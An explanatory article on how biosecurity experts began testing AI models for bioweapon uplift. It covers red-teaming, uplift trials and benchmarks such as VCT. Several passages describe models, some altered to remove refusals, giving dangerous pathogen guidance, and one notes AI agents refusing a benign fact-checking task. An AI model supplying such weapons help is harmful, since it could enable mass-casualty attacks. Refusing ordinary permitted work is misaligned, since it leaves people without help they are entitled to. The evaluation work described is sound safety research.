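# How biosecurity expertise was brought into AI risk evaluation

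## How biosecurity specialists came to test AI models

Biosecurity is the work of preventing people from deliberately misusing biology to cause harm, for example by stealing a virus from a laboratory. Biosafety, a related field, is the prevention of accidents with dangerous biological material, such as a glove tearing while someone handles a virus. Until 2023 neither field had much to do with artificial intelligence. That year, companies that build large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, began asking biosecurity specialists whether their products could help someone make a biological weapon. Governments took up the same question. By late 2026 specialists were working on it in AI companies, non-profits, contracting firms, and state institutes in London and Washington.

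### The profession before AI

Some of these specialists came from arms control. Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist who was involved at nearly every stage of this early history, was a United Nations weapons inspector in Iraq from December 2002 to March 2003. He took part in more than 50 inspections and ran the UN's biological analysis laboratory, according to his speaker's biography, *Rocco Casagrande*. Such an inspector has to decide whether a plant makes vaccines or weapons, and both would use much of the same equipment. Specialists call tools or knowledge "dual-use" when they can serve both beneficial and harmful ends.

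Others worked on threat assessment for biodefence agencies. An analyst writes a threat model, which describes who might attempt an attack, which steps they would have to complete, and what now stops them at each step. A government can use it to decide where a detector, a vaccine stockpile or a stricter rule would do the most good. Biosecurity work also covered legitimate science. In 2011 two laboratories reported altering H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, and the next year the US government told its agencies to review the research they funded for dual-use dangers.

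Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy that Casagrande co-founded, was involved in most of this work. Deloitte, the professional services firm that later bought Gryphon, says the business dates from 2005 and covers biosafety, biosecurity and emergency preparedness.

AI companies had nothing comparable. They did use red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, but Anthropic, the developer of Claude, had relied on crowdworkers, people recruited in large numbers for small tasks, in its earlier published work. Crowdworkers can recognise a slur, but judging whether laboratory instructions would work takes someone who has done the laboratory work, because right and wrong instructions can look equally alarming. Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) states that causing harm often means stringing together many accurate pieces of information. The company's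 staff and the specialists therefore began with a threat model that specified which information is dangerous, how someone would combine it, and how accurate and frequent a model's answers must be before they matter. The specialists also had to learn skills such as jailbreaking a model, which means getting past its trained refusals.

Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) gives two main reasons for starting with biology, though a chatbot might also help with explosives or a cyberattack. A virus can spread far beyond its first target, unlike weapons whose damage stays local. The material obstacles have also weakened, as made-to-order DNA has become cheaper and standard kits and equipment easier to get, so a larger part of what holds an attacker back is missing know-how, which a chatbot might supply. Anthropic described the risk as low probability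 and high impact, and noted that every safety framework from a leading AI developer mentioned it. Anthropic's 2023 account adds a more practical reason. National security bodies already employed people who understood the subject, governments already knew the area, and Anthropic treated biology as a "test project" for a method that it meant to repeat on other threats. Biology came first partly because a profession was ready to test it, so the order of testing is weak evidence about which misuse of AI is the most likely.

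### The events of 2023

Casagrande (2023) wrote in *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific* that his firm had worked with AI developers since February of that year, and that Anthropic had originally approached it to red-team its models. Gryphon used staff with advanced degrees in virology or microbiology. Over about six months, the outside experts spent more than 150 hours with Claude, using a private interface without the public version's monitoring and enforcement tools. Anthropic did not name the firm in its own account, but Semafor identified it in *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* (2023) and quoted Casagrande as saying the models were "a lot more capable than I thought they would be".

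Gryphon then ran another, broader project for Anthropic. It held workshops in which more than 20 biosecurity experts listed the kinds of misuse most worth preventing and the gaps in knowledge that currently prevent them. The list included damage to ecosystems and the disruption of laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, as well as weapons aimed at people. This was traditional threat modelling, except that it also considered whether a chatbot could help someone overcome each obstacle.

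In April 2023 Casagrande introduced officials in Washington to the subject with a stunt. Bloomberg's *The Threat of AI-Made Bioweapons* describes him carrying a small black box into a secure building next door to the White House. The box was slightly larger than a Rubik's Cube and held a dozen test tubes, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington’s Latest Security Obsession* (2024). The tubes contained ingredients that could start a pandemic if assembled correctly, and a chatbot had supplied the recipe.

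Accounts differ on which chatbot helped. Hiebert, in *AI Is Reviving Fears Around Bioterrorism. What's the Real Risk?*, wrote that it was Claude. Dance, in the New York Times report *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons*, traced the contents to Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. According to Dance, Esvelt asked ChatGPT for help, filled the tubes and left a colleague to take the box to the meeting. Dance's account seems more reliable because Dance interviewed Esvelt. Esvelt has since consulted for both Anthropic and OpenAI.

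Bloomberg reported that the box alarmed the officials who saw it, but it was weak evidence of the risk from AI. Esvelt had been warning about engineered pathogens for years and could tell a good answer from a bad one, which a novice could not. The pieces were unassembled, so the laboratory work still had to be done. There was also no way to tell from the box what Esvelt would have packed without ChatGPT.

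Three months later, on 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration that addressed this concern. The White House fact sheet, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), lists biosecurity and cybersecurity among the most significant sources of AI risk. In the commitments themselves, set out in *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies agreed to red-team major new models with the help of "independent domain experts", and to study how a system might "lower barriers to entry" for people seeking biological, chemical or radiological weapons. A threat model describes those barriers, so a company that took the pledge seriously needed someone who could write one.

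The pledge covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, which left out GPT-4 and Claude 2, and it created no body to enforce it. It is hard to say how much the April briefing contributed to the pledge, because Anthropic had also been pressing for the commitments. The company kept pressing afterwards, and within days its chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned a Senate Judiciary panel about biological threats from AI. The Washington Times (2023) reported that Anthropic had raised the same danger at a UN Security Council meeting earlier in July. Anthropic published its account of the red-teaming on 26 July. Eight more companies joined the commitments in September (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). An executive order on AI with provisions on biological materials followed at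 the end of October.

Not all biosecurity specialists thought the alarm was justified. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University, who has interviewed former scientists from the American and Soviet weapons programmes, told Semafor that each stage of a weapons project had needed different, highly trained experts. Much of their knowledge was tacit, meaning practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to pass on in writing. She argued that a model might one day replace some of the experts' work, but not their hands-on skill. Michael Montague of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security added that virologists cannot reliably predict how a new strain will behave in a population, even for COVID-19, the most closely studied virus of our time. Semafor's reporter observed that AI researchers who worried about bioweapons rarely mentioned such arguments.

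The two camps were drawing on different evidence. Casagrande's team had watched models answer hard questions, while Ben Ouagrham-Gormley had studied why well-funded programmes struggled even when they had plenty of answers. Their main disagreement was over whether would-be attackers are shorter of information or skill, and in 2023 nobody had an experiment large enough to settle it.

In a statement to Senator Chuck Schumer's Senate forum on AI on 6 December 2023, Casagrande wrote that he was "surprised and dismayed" by what the models could already provide. But he acknowledged that red-teaming alone could not establish whether this knowledge by itself would enable an attacker, or whether an attacker would do better with an LLM than with a search engine or a library. The research organisation RAND had run a first trial in collaboration with Gryphon, but it used too few teams to give more than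 preliminary results. Casagrande called the lack of a large, rigorous comparison a "major shortcoming" of the work so far.

### With the model and without it

The comparison that Casagrande wanted is the one by which all later evidence has to be judged: what a person can do with the model, against what the same person can do without it. The difference is uplift, meaning the gain in a person's performance from using an AI model, over what other tools already allow. For a task that a person either completes or fails, it is a subtraction:

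uplift = P(success with the model) − P(success without the model)

Testing a model by itself doesn't show how well people perform with it or without it, so it can't measure uplift. If a chatbot answers 95 of 100 virology questions correctly, but a student with a search engine would have found 94 of the answers anyway, the chatbot has added almost nothing. A chatbot that is wrong half the time could still provide large uplift if it gets the student past the one step where everyone else gives up.

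Testing the same person with and without an AI model would skew the comparison, because they would know more the second time. Uplift studies therefore divide people of similar background into two groups, give one group the model and the other only the internet or another baseline tool, and compare the results.

The amount of uplift a test finds depends heavily on who takes part. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it turned on stronger protections because it could no longer rule out uplift to people with basic training in science or engineering. A practising virologist is much more likely than they are to succeed without the model, and may gain less from it or gain at steps a beginner never reaches.

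Measured uplift also depends on the baseline, which changes over time. Anthropic proposed a search engine as the baseline in 2023 and, two years later, whatever alternative is easiest to reach, which it took to be the internet. But search engines now return AI-written answers, and anyone can download a capable model. An experiment that compares this year's model with this year's internet measures only the latest gain, and the gain over the internet of 2022 may be far greater. A developer could truthfully report a small uplift for every release in a series while the total kept growing.

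### Where the specialists work now

The AI companies have brought much of the expertise in-house. In September 2026, Anthropic advertised for a *Research Manager, Biological Safety* to manage the engineers who build its biological evaluations and its safety classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen a model's inputs and outputs and block dangerous ones. Another Anthropic advertisement, for a biotechnology policy lead, mentions other teams for weapons safeguards and red-teaming, and continued testing with outside biosecurity practitioners. Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) reported that OpenAI was offering a base salary of $295,000 to $445,000 for a researcher in biological and chemical risks, and described talent as "flocking to the private sector instead of government".

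Gryphon no longer exists as a separate firm. In April 2024, Deloitte announced that it had acquired substantially all of the consultancy's assets (Deloitte, 2024). In January 2026, Casagrande appeared at the CES technology show as Deloitte's managing director for health security, and his subjects included the safety of AI models (CES, *Rocco Casagrande*). The connection with Anthropic seems to have continued after the sale. *SecureBio*, a second-hand summary of Anthropic's safety report on its April 2026 model, Claude Mythos Preview, lists Deloitte as co-developer of a set of long virology tasks, alongside the contractor Signature Science and the non-profit SecureBio.

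SecureBio is the non-profit with the widest reach in this work. Its executive director, Ben Mueller, and its director of AI, Seth Donoughe, report in *SecureBio AI* (2026) that the AI team tripled its headcount in 2025 and that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI all cited its tests in their safety documents. The team licenses tests to several of the leading developers, and it won a research contract from the US government's testing institute and a part in one from the European Union's AI Office. By June 2026 it had finished a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for scoring models) for the US institute, according to Tessa and Anemone (2026) in *GCBR Organization Updates, June 2026*, a newsletter on catastrophic biological risks.

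Active Site, another non-profit, runs experiments in a wet lab, a laboratory for physical rather than computer-based biological work. Tessa and Anemone reported that it had moved into 15,000 square feet in Kendall Square, a biotechnology district near Boston. RAND researchers are also still working in the field, studying whether AI agents (models that carry out tasks with little supervision) reduce the expertise needed to make a weapon, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026).

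The people in these newer groups have a different background from Casagrande's. They came from pandemic prevention, which aims to limit outbreaks whatever their cause, and they brought laboratory skills more than experience of weapons programmes. Joe Torres, Active Site's executive director, worked on broad-spectrum antivirals before turning to AI trials, according to his profile at MATS, a research mentoring programme. His co-founder Alex Kleinman came from vaccine development, according to MATS's *Active Site*. Jasper Götting, SecureBio's head of AI research, is a virologist who had been studying how to disinfect air with ultraviolet light, by his own account to MATS.

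The organizations that fund and run these tests form a fairly small, connected group. The Frontier Model Forum, a joint body of the large AI developers, has given SecureBio several grants. The Forum also announced in *Latest from the FMF* that it was funding a large wet-lab study with Sentinel Bio, a pandemic-prevention charity. These ties don't make the results wrong, but they mean that a company's internal test and a government's external check may come from the same supplier, and two results from one supplier are weaker evidence than two independent ones.

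Governments have intelligence on who is trying to obtain a weapon, which companies cannot get by hiring. AI Security Institute's *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio*, an advertisement that closed in September 2026, describes the British institute's Chem-Bio team as made up of virologists, bacteriologists, behavioural scientists, biosecurity experts and long-serving policy specialists. Recruits must pass government security vetting, and the institute gets access to several leading models before release. An undated advertisement, AISI's *Workstream Lead Chem Bio*, put the team at around 20 people, and the institute planned to expand the work greatly over the following year. Most of its salary offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000, and even the top of that range is well under OpenAI's starting figure.

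The American counterpart has changed its name twice. It began as the AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a change that followed the federal government's decision to adopt "super intelligence" as its term for AI, as Terrill (2026) reported in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*. Biosecurity has remained part of its work through both changes, and the centre's mission page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists it among the "demonstrable risks" on which evaluations will focus. The centre also leads a taskforce on testing AI for national security risks, which by May 2026 drew on more than ten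 agencies, according to NIST.

Staffing looks like CAISSI's weak point. CyberScoop reported in 2026 that the centre's director, Chris Fall, had left and that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would fill in. In an earlier notice seeking a scientist to evaluate biological AI models, NIST invoked special hiring powers for occupations with a "severe shortage of candidates". The centre has bought in some of the expertise it lacks. Signature Science (2025) announced an agreement worth up to $3 million to build chemical and biological benchmarks for it. CAISSI has its own Chem/Bio team, which runs evaluations and works with experts in government and industry, but NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, last updated on 30 September 2026, lists the team as not hiring.

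## Expert red-teaming of AI models

Biosecurity specialists began their work on AI with red-teaming, which requires neither volunteers nor a laboratory. Developers still rely on it when they decide how to release a model. Red-teaming can find dangerous answers that nobody at the company would have recognised, but it is much harder to use it to judge how much those answers would help a non-expert. Most of the argument about red-teaming since 2023 has been about this difficulty.

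### How the specialists work

Specialists start with a threat model, identify where an attacker would get stuck for lack of knowledge, and write questions about those points. Gryphon wrote several dozen for Anthropic, as Casagrande explained in his statement to the Senate forum. The questions covered the whole technical pathway, from choosing an agent to acquiring, producing and releasing it. Questions on virology alone could overstate the risk from a model that answers them well but fails on a later step, or understate the risk from one that fails on virology but could help a trained virologist with everything else.

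The specialists then put the questions to a version of the model without its public safeguards. This lets them learn what the model would provide if someone got past the safeguards or stole the model. If they tested the public version and it refused, they would learn only that the refusal worked that day. Anthropic advised in 2023 that specialists and AI engineers should expect to spend more than 100 hours together on a subject.

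The last step is to grade the answers for both accuracy and usefulness, since an accurate answer may be no better than a textbook and one with mistakes may still save someone a month. A recent example is in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, its April 2026 model. (A system card is a developer's report on a model's tests and safeguards.) More than a dozen experts, including virologists, immunologists and synthetic biologists, scored the model's uplift from 0 to 4. A 0 meant nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search, a 2 meant specific information that saves an expert meaningful time, and a 4 meant rare insight that few experts could supply. The graders also rated, from 0 to 3, whether the resulting plan would work.

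The median uplift score was 2. Two of the biology experts gave a 3, comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and nobody gave a 4. Most of the experts arrived at a plan with only narrow gaps, but closing them still took substantial outside expertise. They complained that the model favoured over-complicated approaches and stated guesses as confidently as established facts. Anthropic calls these scores uplift, but they record an expert's opinion of how much the model would help. No comparison group attempted the same task without the model, so there was no baseline success rate to compare against.

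### Why they repeat the questions

An LLM picks its words partly by chance, so it can answer the same question correctly one time and incorrectly the next. Gryphon therefore asked each of its questions at least ten times. The danger of a model that is right only some of the time depends on who uses it.

Suppose a task has eight steps, and the model answers a question about any one of them correctly 80% of the time. Someone who asks once per step and believes every answer will get all eight right with a probability of

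0.8^8 ≈ 0.17

or about one time in six. A model that seems reliable on single questions can be a poor guide to a long project.

Now suppose that the model is much worse, with an accuracy of 30%, but the user asks each question ten times. The chance that at least one of the ten answers is right is

1 − 0.7^10 ≈ 0.97

An expert who can spot the right answer whenever it appears would have one for all eight steps about 80% of the time (0.972^8). A novice using the same model, who can't tell right answers from wrong ones and picks one at random for each step, would get all eight right about once in 15,000 attempts (0.3^8).

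This calculation treats every answer as independent, but a model that has learnt something false may repeat it every time. It also assumes that a novice picks at random, when a novice can check at least some answers against a textbook. Even so, the gap between the two users is so large that a tester who reports only that the model can answer a question has left out something important, which is whether the user can tell which answer is correct.

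Repetition also lets testers compare models. With Anthropic's help, Gryphon tested versions that simulated the performance of models from several months or a year earlier, using more than a dozen questions asked 10,000 times. With only ten answers, a tester could easily mistake luck for progress, because a model that is right 40% of the time will score three out of ten about as often as five. No expert could comfortably mark thousands of answers by hand, and Anthropic wanted the specialists' knowledge turned into automated question sets that it could run on every new model.

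### What Gryphon and Anthropic found

Casagrande reported that the models could give useful, accurate and detailed information at every step of the pathway. They answered almost every question correctly at least some of the time, and some critical ones nearly always, though they often made mistakes or invented things.

How the models could help depended on the user's training. They would help an experienced scientist with the later steps, which scientific training doesn't cover. They could help people with less training to choose and obtain an agent, and to fix procedures that had gone wrong. A member of the Gryphon team who had done postdoctoral research in a laboratory that studies a pandemic-capable virus found that the models could troubleshoot common problems with that virus at a postdoctoral level, a judgement that hardly anyone at an AI company could have made.

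In its own, more restrained summary, Anthropic reported that expert-level answers were infrequent in most of the areas the specialists tested but common in some. The company thought a model without safeguards could help an attacker work faster than with the internet alone, and could make some new tasks possible. It described both effects as "likely small today, but growing relatively fast".

The best evidence for the growth was that older versions of the models did significantly worse. Casagrande expected the next generation to make fewer of the mistakes his team had seen. He added that the same study a year earlier would probably have found a low risk, because the models of the time did not understand scientific concepts.

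Through the red-teaming, Anthropic also found that fairly simple changes in training reduced harmful answers, and that filters made it harder to collect the chain of expert-level answers an attacker would need. Gryphon's later workshops added to the list of things to prevent, including the use of a model to reconstruct passages redacted from sensitive scientific documents. A set of questions about weapons might never have revealed that risk.

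### The forecast of two to three years

In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), given to the Senate panel on 25 July, Amodei wrote that the models of the day could fill in some of the difficult steps, but "incompletely and unreliably". He wrote that a "straightforward extrapolation" suggested a substantial risk that models would be able to fill in all the missing pieces in two to three years, unless developers put safeguards in place. This could greatly increase the number of people able to carry out a large-scale biological attack.

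The period he named ran from July 2025 to July 2026. When it began, Anthropic had already turned on its stronger protections for Claude Opus 4. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote in a system card that it was treating Claude Mythos 5 as capable of helping with weapons of known types, and that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". The company's current model page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, warns that people could misuse the biology skills of models in this class to create dangerous weapons.

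On this evidence, the forecast was right about the direction and roughly right about the timing. There is less support for its claim about "all the missing pieces". When Anthropic asked biologists with PhD-level training to plan a catastrophe with Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026, none produced a plan without critical shortcomings. Amodei's forecast was about models without adequate safeguards, so the absence of an AI-assisted catastrophe doesn't refute it. Anthropic made the forecast and also supplied most of the evidence for judging it.

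### The MIT exercises and the missing comparison

Esvelt's group at MIT studied how non-scientists used chatbots. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) described a class in which three groups of three or four non-scientists had an hour to ask chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. The chatbots named four candidate viruses, outlined how scientists make them, and suggested ways to get around missing skills and suppliers' checks. The paper concluded that once scientists credibly identify a virus able to cause a pandemic, LLMs will make it accessible to many people, including some with little laboratory experience.

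A single class is limited evidence for such a broad conclusion. Soice and colleagues called it a qualitative exercise rather than a rigorous experiment, and they thought none of the four viruses was especially likely to cause a deliberate pandemic. The students had also heard experts lecture on biological risk beforehand. The paper's specialists pointed out that the chatbots had left out a requirement for making one of the viruses. A novice working alone might have discovered it only after months of effort.

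The group's next exercise was more careful. For *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) recruited 17 people, from complete non-experts to graduate students in synthetic biology. The exercise used Llama-2, a model whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) Meta had released for anyone to download. Participants had one to three hours to find out how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus. The organisers chose this virus because immunity to its modern descendants would probably stop it from spreading today.

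Each participant questioned two versions of the model: the one Meta had released and one that developers had altered so that it would not refuse requests. Participants were told to pretend they wanted to kill people and to say so openly, and 11 of the 17 followed these instructions closely. The released version almost always refused such requests, as the organisers expected a well-protected future model to do, while the altered version nearly always tried to answer.

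The organisers then checked the conversations against a private list of the information that each route to the virus required. Nobody completed a route, although one person came very close. Participants lost a lot of time to facts and references that the model had invented. When the organisers tested the altered model themselves, however, it could guide a user through the easiest route in 30 minutes, provided the user recognised and ignored its errors. It could also supply all the information the participants had missed when asked the right questions. Although this was not its main purpose, the hackathon is therefore good evidence of how much a user's expertise affects what they can get from the model.

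Neither exercise had a group that worked with the internet alone. *Propaganda or Science*, a long critique by the pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn (2023), centered on this gap. 1a3orn argued that to justify restricting a model, researchers must show that it offers something attackers couldn't easily get elsewhere, and that the lack of this is what holds them back. An exercise with no comparison group can show neither. People who spend an hour with a chatbot will always learn something, so the result would have looked alarming whether or not the chatbot mattered. After a handful of Google searches, 1a3orn believed that a non-expert could easily find most of what had alarmed the MIT group.

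Gopal and colleagues had anticipated the objection. They claimed only that a model makes the information quicker to find and easier to understand, not that it was unobtainable elsewhere, and that "ease and apparent feasibility impact behavior". 1a3orn replied that if search engines had been invented in 2020, someone could have written the same paragraph about Google. The claim about ease is plausible, especially for better models than Llama-2, but the hackathon did not test it, because nobody measured how easy the same work was with a search engine. In the discussion below *Propaganda or Science*, an employee of SecureBio, where several of the hackathon's organisers worked, agreed that none of the papers showed an increase in risk from the models current at the time, and hoped for a repeat with a control group.

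Developers were coming to the same view. Anthropic had already proposed comparing models with a search engine. In January 2024, OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* cited both MIT papers and Anthropic's work, and made it a design principle to measure risk as improvement over existing resources. RAND published its full controlled trial the same month, and Walsh (2024) reported that it found no increase in the risk of an attack.

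### The transcripts of April 2026

Red-teaming continued alongside the controlled trials, mostly in private. In April 2026 some of the specialists took their results to the press, and Dance's report for The New York Times drew on more than a dozen of their conversations with chatbots.

David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University who has advised the US government on biological threats, told the paper about a chatbot that an AI company had hired him to test the previous summer, before its release. The chatbot explained how to alter a well-known pathogen so that it would resist treatment, and how to release it in a public place. "It was answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it," he said. As the hackathon showed, part of an expert's advantage is knowing what to ask, and a model that answers questions users haven't thought of gives them some of that advantage. The company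 added safeguards after his test, but Relman considered them insufficient. He would not name the company because he had signed a confidentiality agreement.

Esvelt shared conversations with ChatGPT about airborne dispersal, with Gemini about livestock diseases and with Claude about a new toxin. A scientist who requested anonymity had asked Google's Deep Research, a tool that writes long answers from online sources, for a protocol for a virus that once caused a pandemic. He thought the 8,000-word answer contained errors but could still significantly help someone with bad intentions.

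Anthropic, Google and OpenAI replied that the conversations did not contain enough detail to let someone cause harm. Google added that its biologists had found only public and harmless information in Esvelt's Gemini conversations. It also said its newest models would no longer answer the more serious requests, including the one for the protocol. Esvelt thought a biologist could fairly easily adapt Claude's toxin, which was designed for rodents, for use on people. Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, disagreed, and distinguished "plausible-sounding text" from what a person would need to act. She also said Anthropic accepts some unnecessary refusals in biology as a precaution.

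The New York Times showed the transcripts to seven outside experts. Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security called some of the ideas for spreading infection "remarkably creative and realistic". Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert, thought the transcripts could help skilled biologists, who often find it harder to turn a virus into a weapon than to make one. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai in New York, doubted that an amateur could make a virus, and compared the task to taking apart a Swiss watch and putting it back together. But he too worried about experienced people using AI.

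Kuhn's point matches Gryphon's finding three years earlier that models helped experienced scientists with steps outside their training. The transcripts are better evidence about such scientists than about beginners. Even for experienced scientists the evidence is limited, because those who supplied the transcripts chose which conversations to share, and the newspaper withheld the details readers would need to judge whether Esvelt or Sanderford is right.

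### What an expert's judgement can establish

Red-teaming transferred well from biosecurity as a way of finding faults. A single accurate answer to a dangerous question may be reason enough for a company to block it, even without a control group, but someone has to recognise the danger. "Anything where there isn't an expert warning them, they can't fix," Esvelt told The New York Times. He said Anthropic had adjusted Claude to refuse questions about one agricultural threat, though the paper's reporters still got details about it.

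The method transferred less well to AI as a measure of risk. A weapons inspector imagining how a state might hide a programme can fairly stand in for the trained people who would hide it. But much of the worry about chatbots concerns novices, and experts are poor stand-ins for them. Experts ask better questions, discard wrong answers without much thought, and fill gaps from their own knowledge, so they can credit the model with a plan they partly wrote themselves. They are fair stand-ins when the threat is a well-resourced team of scientists, which developers have begun to worry about more as models improve.

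Experts also have trouble judging answers outside their own speciality. Several people who tested Claude Mythos Preview for Anthropic found it most helpful in the subjects they knew least about. One cautioned that this might be partly because people miss errors in unfamiliar subjects. The pathway to a weapon involves several fields, so no single expert can grade answers about all of it.

Other scientists could correct some of these biases if they saw the questions, answers and grades, but they usually can't see them because the material might help an attacker. 1a3orn asked whether the experts in Anthropic's first project had also spent 150 hours looking for the same knowledge on the internet, and the published account doesn't include this information. The SecureBio employee who commented on *Propaganda or Science* defended keeping dangerous examples private, but conceded that someone who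 misreads a secret example is still wrong. Such an error could last for years among people who trust one another.

*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment from 2026, estimated that Anthropic's judgement of the model's chemical and biological risk might rest on fewer than ten experts, with only three covering chemical weapons. The reviewers agreed with Anthropic, on the public evidence, that the model probably couldn't replace the specialists needed for a novel weapon. But they found no sign that any third party had checked the biological and chemical claims before release, although outsiders had examined the model for other dangers. They proposed that Anthropic give an independent assessor all the unpublished data and let the assessor publish only the conclusions.

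## Question sets written by biologists

An AI company can pay specialists once to write a benchmark's questions and agree on the answers, then use a computer to test and score every later model. People can compare the scores across models, companies and years. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, found that benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

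The drawback of a fixed list of questions is that nobody can follow up an odd answer. Relman learned that a chatbot would answer questions he had not thought to ask, which he could not have learned from such a list.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

Ho and Berg consider the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which SecureBio published in April 2025, the most informative of the public benchmarks. Dozens of virologists with PhD-level training contributed to its 322 questions. A typical question describes a laboratory problem, often with an image, and lists several statements about it. To score, a person or model must select all the true statements and no false ones. A question with five statements has 32 possible answers, so guessing rarely works.

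The writers focused on what virologists learn at the bench and seldom write down, so that a search engine would not find the answers. They seem to have succeeded, since Ho and Berg report that the expert virologists who later took the test averaged only 22.1%, even with internet access.

The virologists who took the test answered questions from their own sub-areas. A general test would have understated their expertise, because someone who has spent a career on one family of viruses may know little about growing another. OpenAI's o3, released the same month as the test, scored 43.8%. When the test's makers compared o3 with each virologist on the questions chosen for that person, it outscored 94% of them.

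Specialists with a search engine averaged 22% in their own field, so a beginner with one will hardly do better. This weakens a common objection to the early red-teaming, that chatbots only repeat what anyone could find with a search engine.

o3's score of 44% is much weaker evidence that anyone could make a virus with its help. The model got more than half of the questions wrong, and a novice would have no good way of telling which. The experts' low scores, about 22%, also raise a doubt about the test. These experts presumably grow viruses successfully, so a virologist evidently doesn't need a high score to do the work. In the lab, they can repeat a failed experiment, ask a colleague or fall back on a method they know. It is therefore hard to say how much skill a score of 44% represents.

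The comparison also pits a model on its own against an expert on their own, so it does not measure uplift.

### Harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge

A benchmark that directly tested the most dangerous knowledge would need a dangerous answer key, so most designers test related knowledge instead. The biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark has 1,273 multiple-choice questions about broadly hazardous knowledge. Ho and Berg thought many of them read like a science quiz, possibly because the designers wanted the set mainly for research on making models "unlearn" such material.

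Another approach is to keep the task realistic but have the model plan work on a harmless microbe instead of a dangerous one. This assumes that the techniques carry over from one to the other. Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models*, argued that a model's knowledge may not carry over. Scientists have published less about laboratory work with tightly controlled pathogens than about common laboratory bacteria, but historians have written a lot about how states used some of those pathogens as weapons. A model trained on this literature could do better or worse on the real agent than on its stand-in, and a tester who uses only the stand-in won't find out which.

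Their alternative has 1,010 open-ended prompts about bacterial threats, including steps towards an attack that have little to do with biology. It names real agents but omits reference answers, which makes it less hazardous to keep and share. In a pilot on one openly available model, whose name they withheld, 15 specialists graded 942 responses. The team had already excluded a few in which the model mistook the name of a bacterium for Brussels sprouts. The specialists scored accuracy, completeness, novelty and danger, and estimated how likely an ordinary user would be to accept the answer and stop looking. Few benchmarks record anything like this last measure, which matters a good deal for novices because they may confidently accept a wrong answer.

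But there was no answer key, so each specialist had to grade between 200 and 400 responses by hand. The evaluation lost much of the speed that makes benchmarks attractive and became similar to expert red-teaming.

Other groups have compared models with experts or students on their own question sets. Britain's AI Security Institute wrote questions meant to be hard to answer with a search engine, and found that leading models did about as well as biology PhD students who had an hour per question and could look anything up. Ho and Berg counted more than 30 models across several RAND analyses. On most of the public biology benchmarks they charted, models were below the expert baseline in early 2023 and clearly above it by mid-2025. The agreement between groups makes it unlikely that VCT's result was specific to one test. It doesn't establish what ability the tests measure, because nearly all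 of them score written answers.

### Scores in late 2026

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) states that OpenAI's current flagship, released on 17 November, scored about 61% on VCT. That is roughly three points higher than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and 17 higher than o3 scored 19 months earlier. The model also scored about 61% on VCT-v2, a revised edition that SecureBio designed to make shortcuts, such as spotting patterns in the wording, less effective. The matching scores suggest that such shortcuts explain little of the result.

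SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that the model, which OpenAI released to selected organisations in June 2026, outscored every individual expert on each of four knowledge benchmarks. It scored 68% on one of them, World-Class Biology, which covers niche facts that only a handful of specialists in the world know. Testers can no longer use the experts' scores to interpret further gains on VCT, but they can still use the benchmark to rank models, since none is near 100%.

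In the latest results, SecureBio recorded a modest gain for GPT-6.2 Astra on a test about human pathogens but lower scores on molecular biology and World-Class Biology, and saw no distinct step change. Bryce Cai of SecureBio explained in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* that the main goal of a single evaluation is to measure one specific capability, so a model can improve on one evaluation and do worse on another.

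These figures leave out any question that the model refused to answer. If a model declines 20 questions out of 100 and gets 49 of the other 80 right, its corrected score is 61%, although it answered fewer than half of all the questions correctly. The correction makes sense for a tester who wants to know what the model could do if someone removed its safeguards, but it overstates the help an ordinary user gets. Stephen Turner, a data scientist at the University of Virginia who spent years in biodefence contracting, ran into such refusals when he asked a team of AI agents to check the facts in his review of biosecurity benchmarks. Nearly every model he tried refused at some point, and he did the checking himself.

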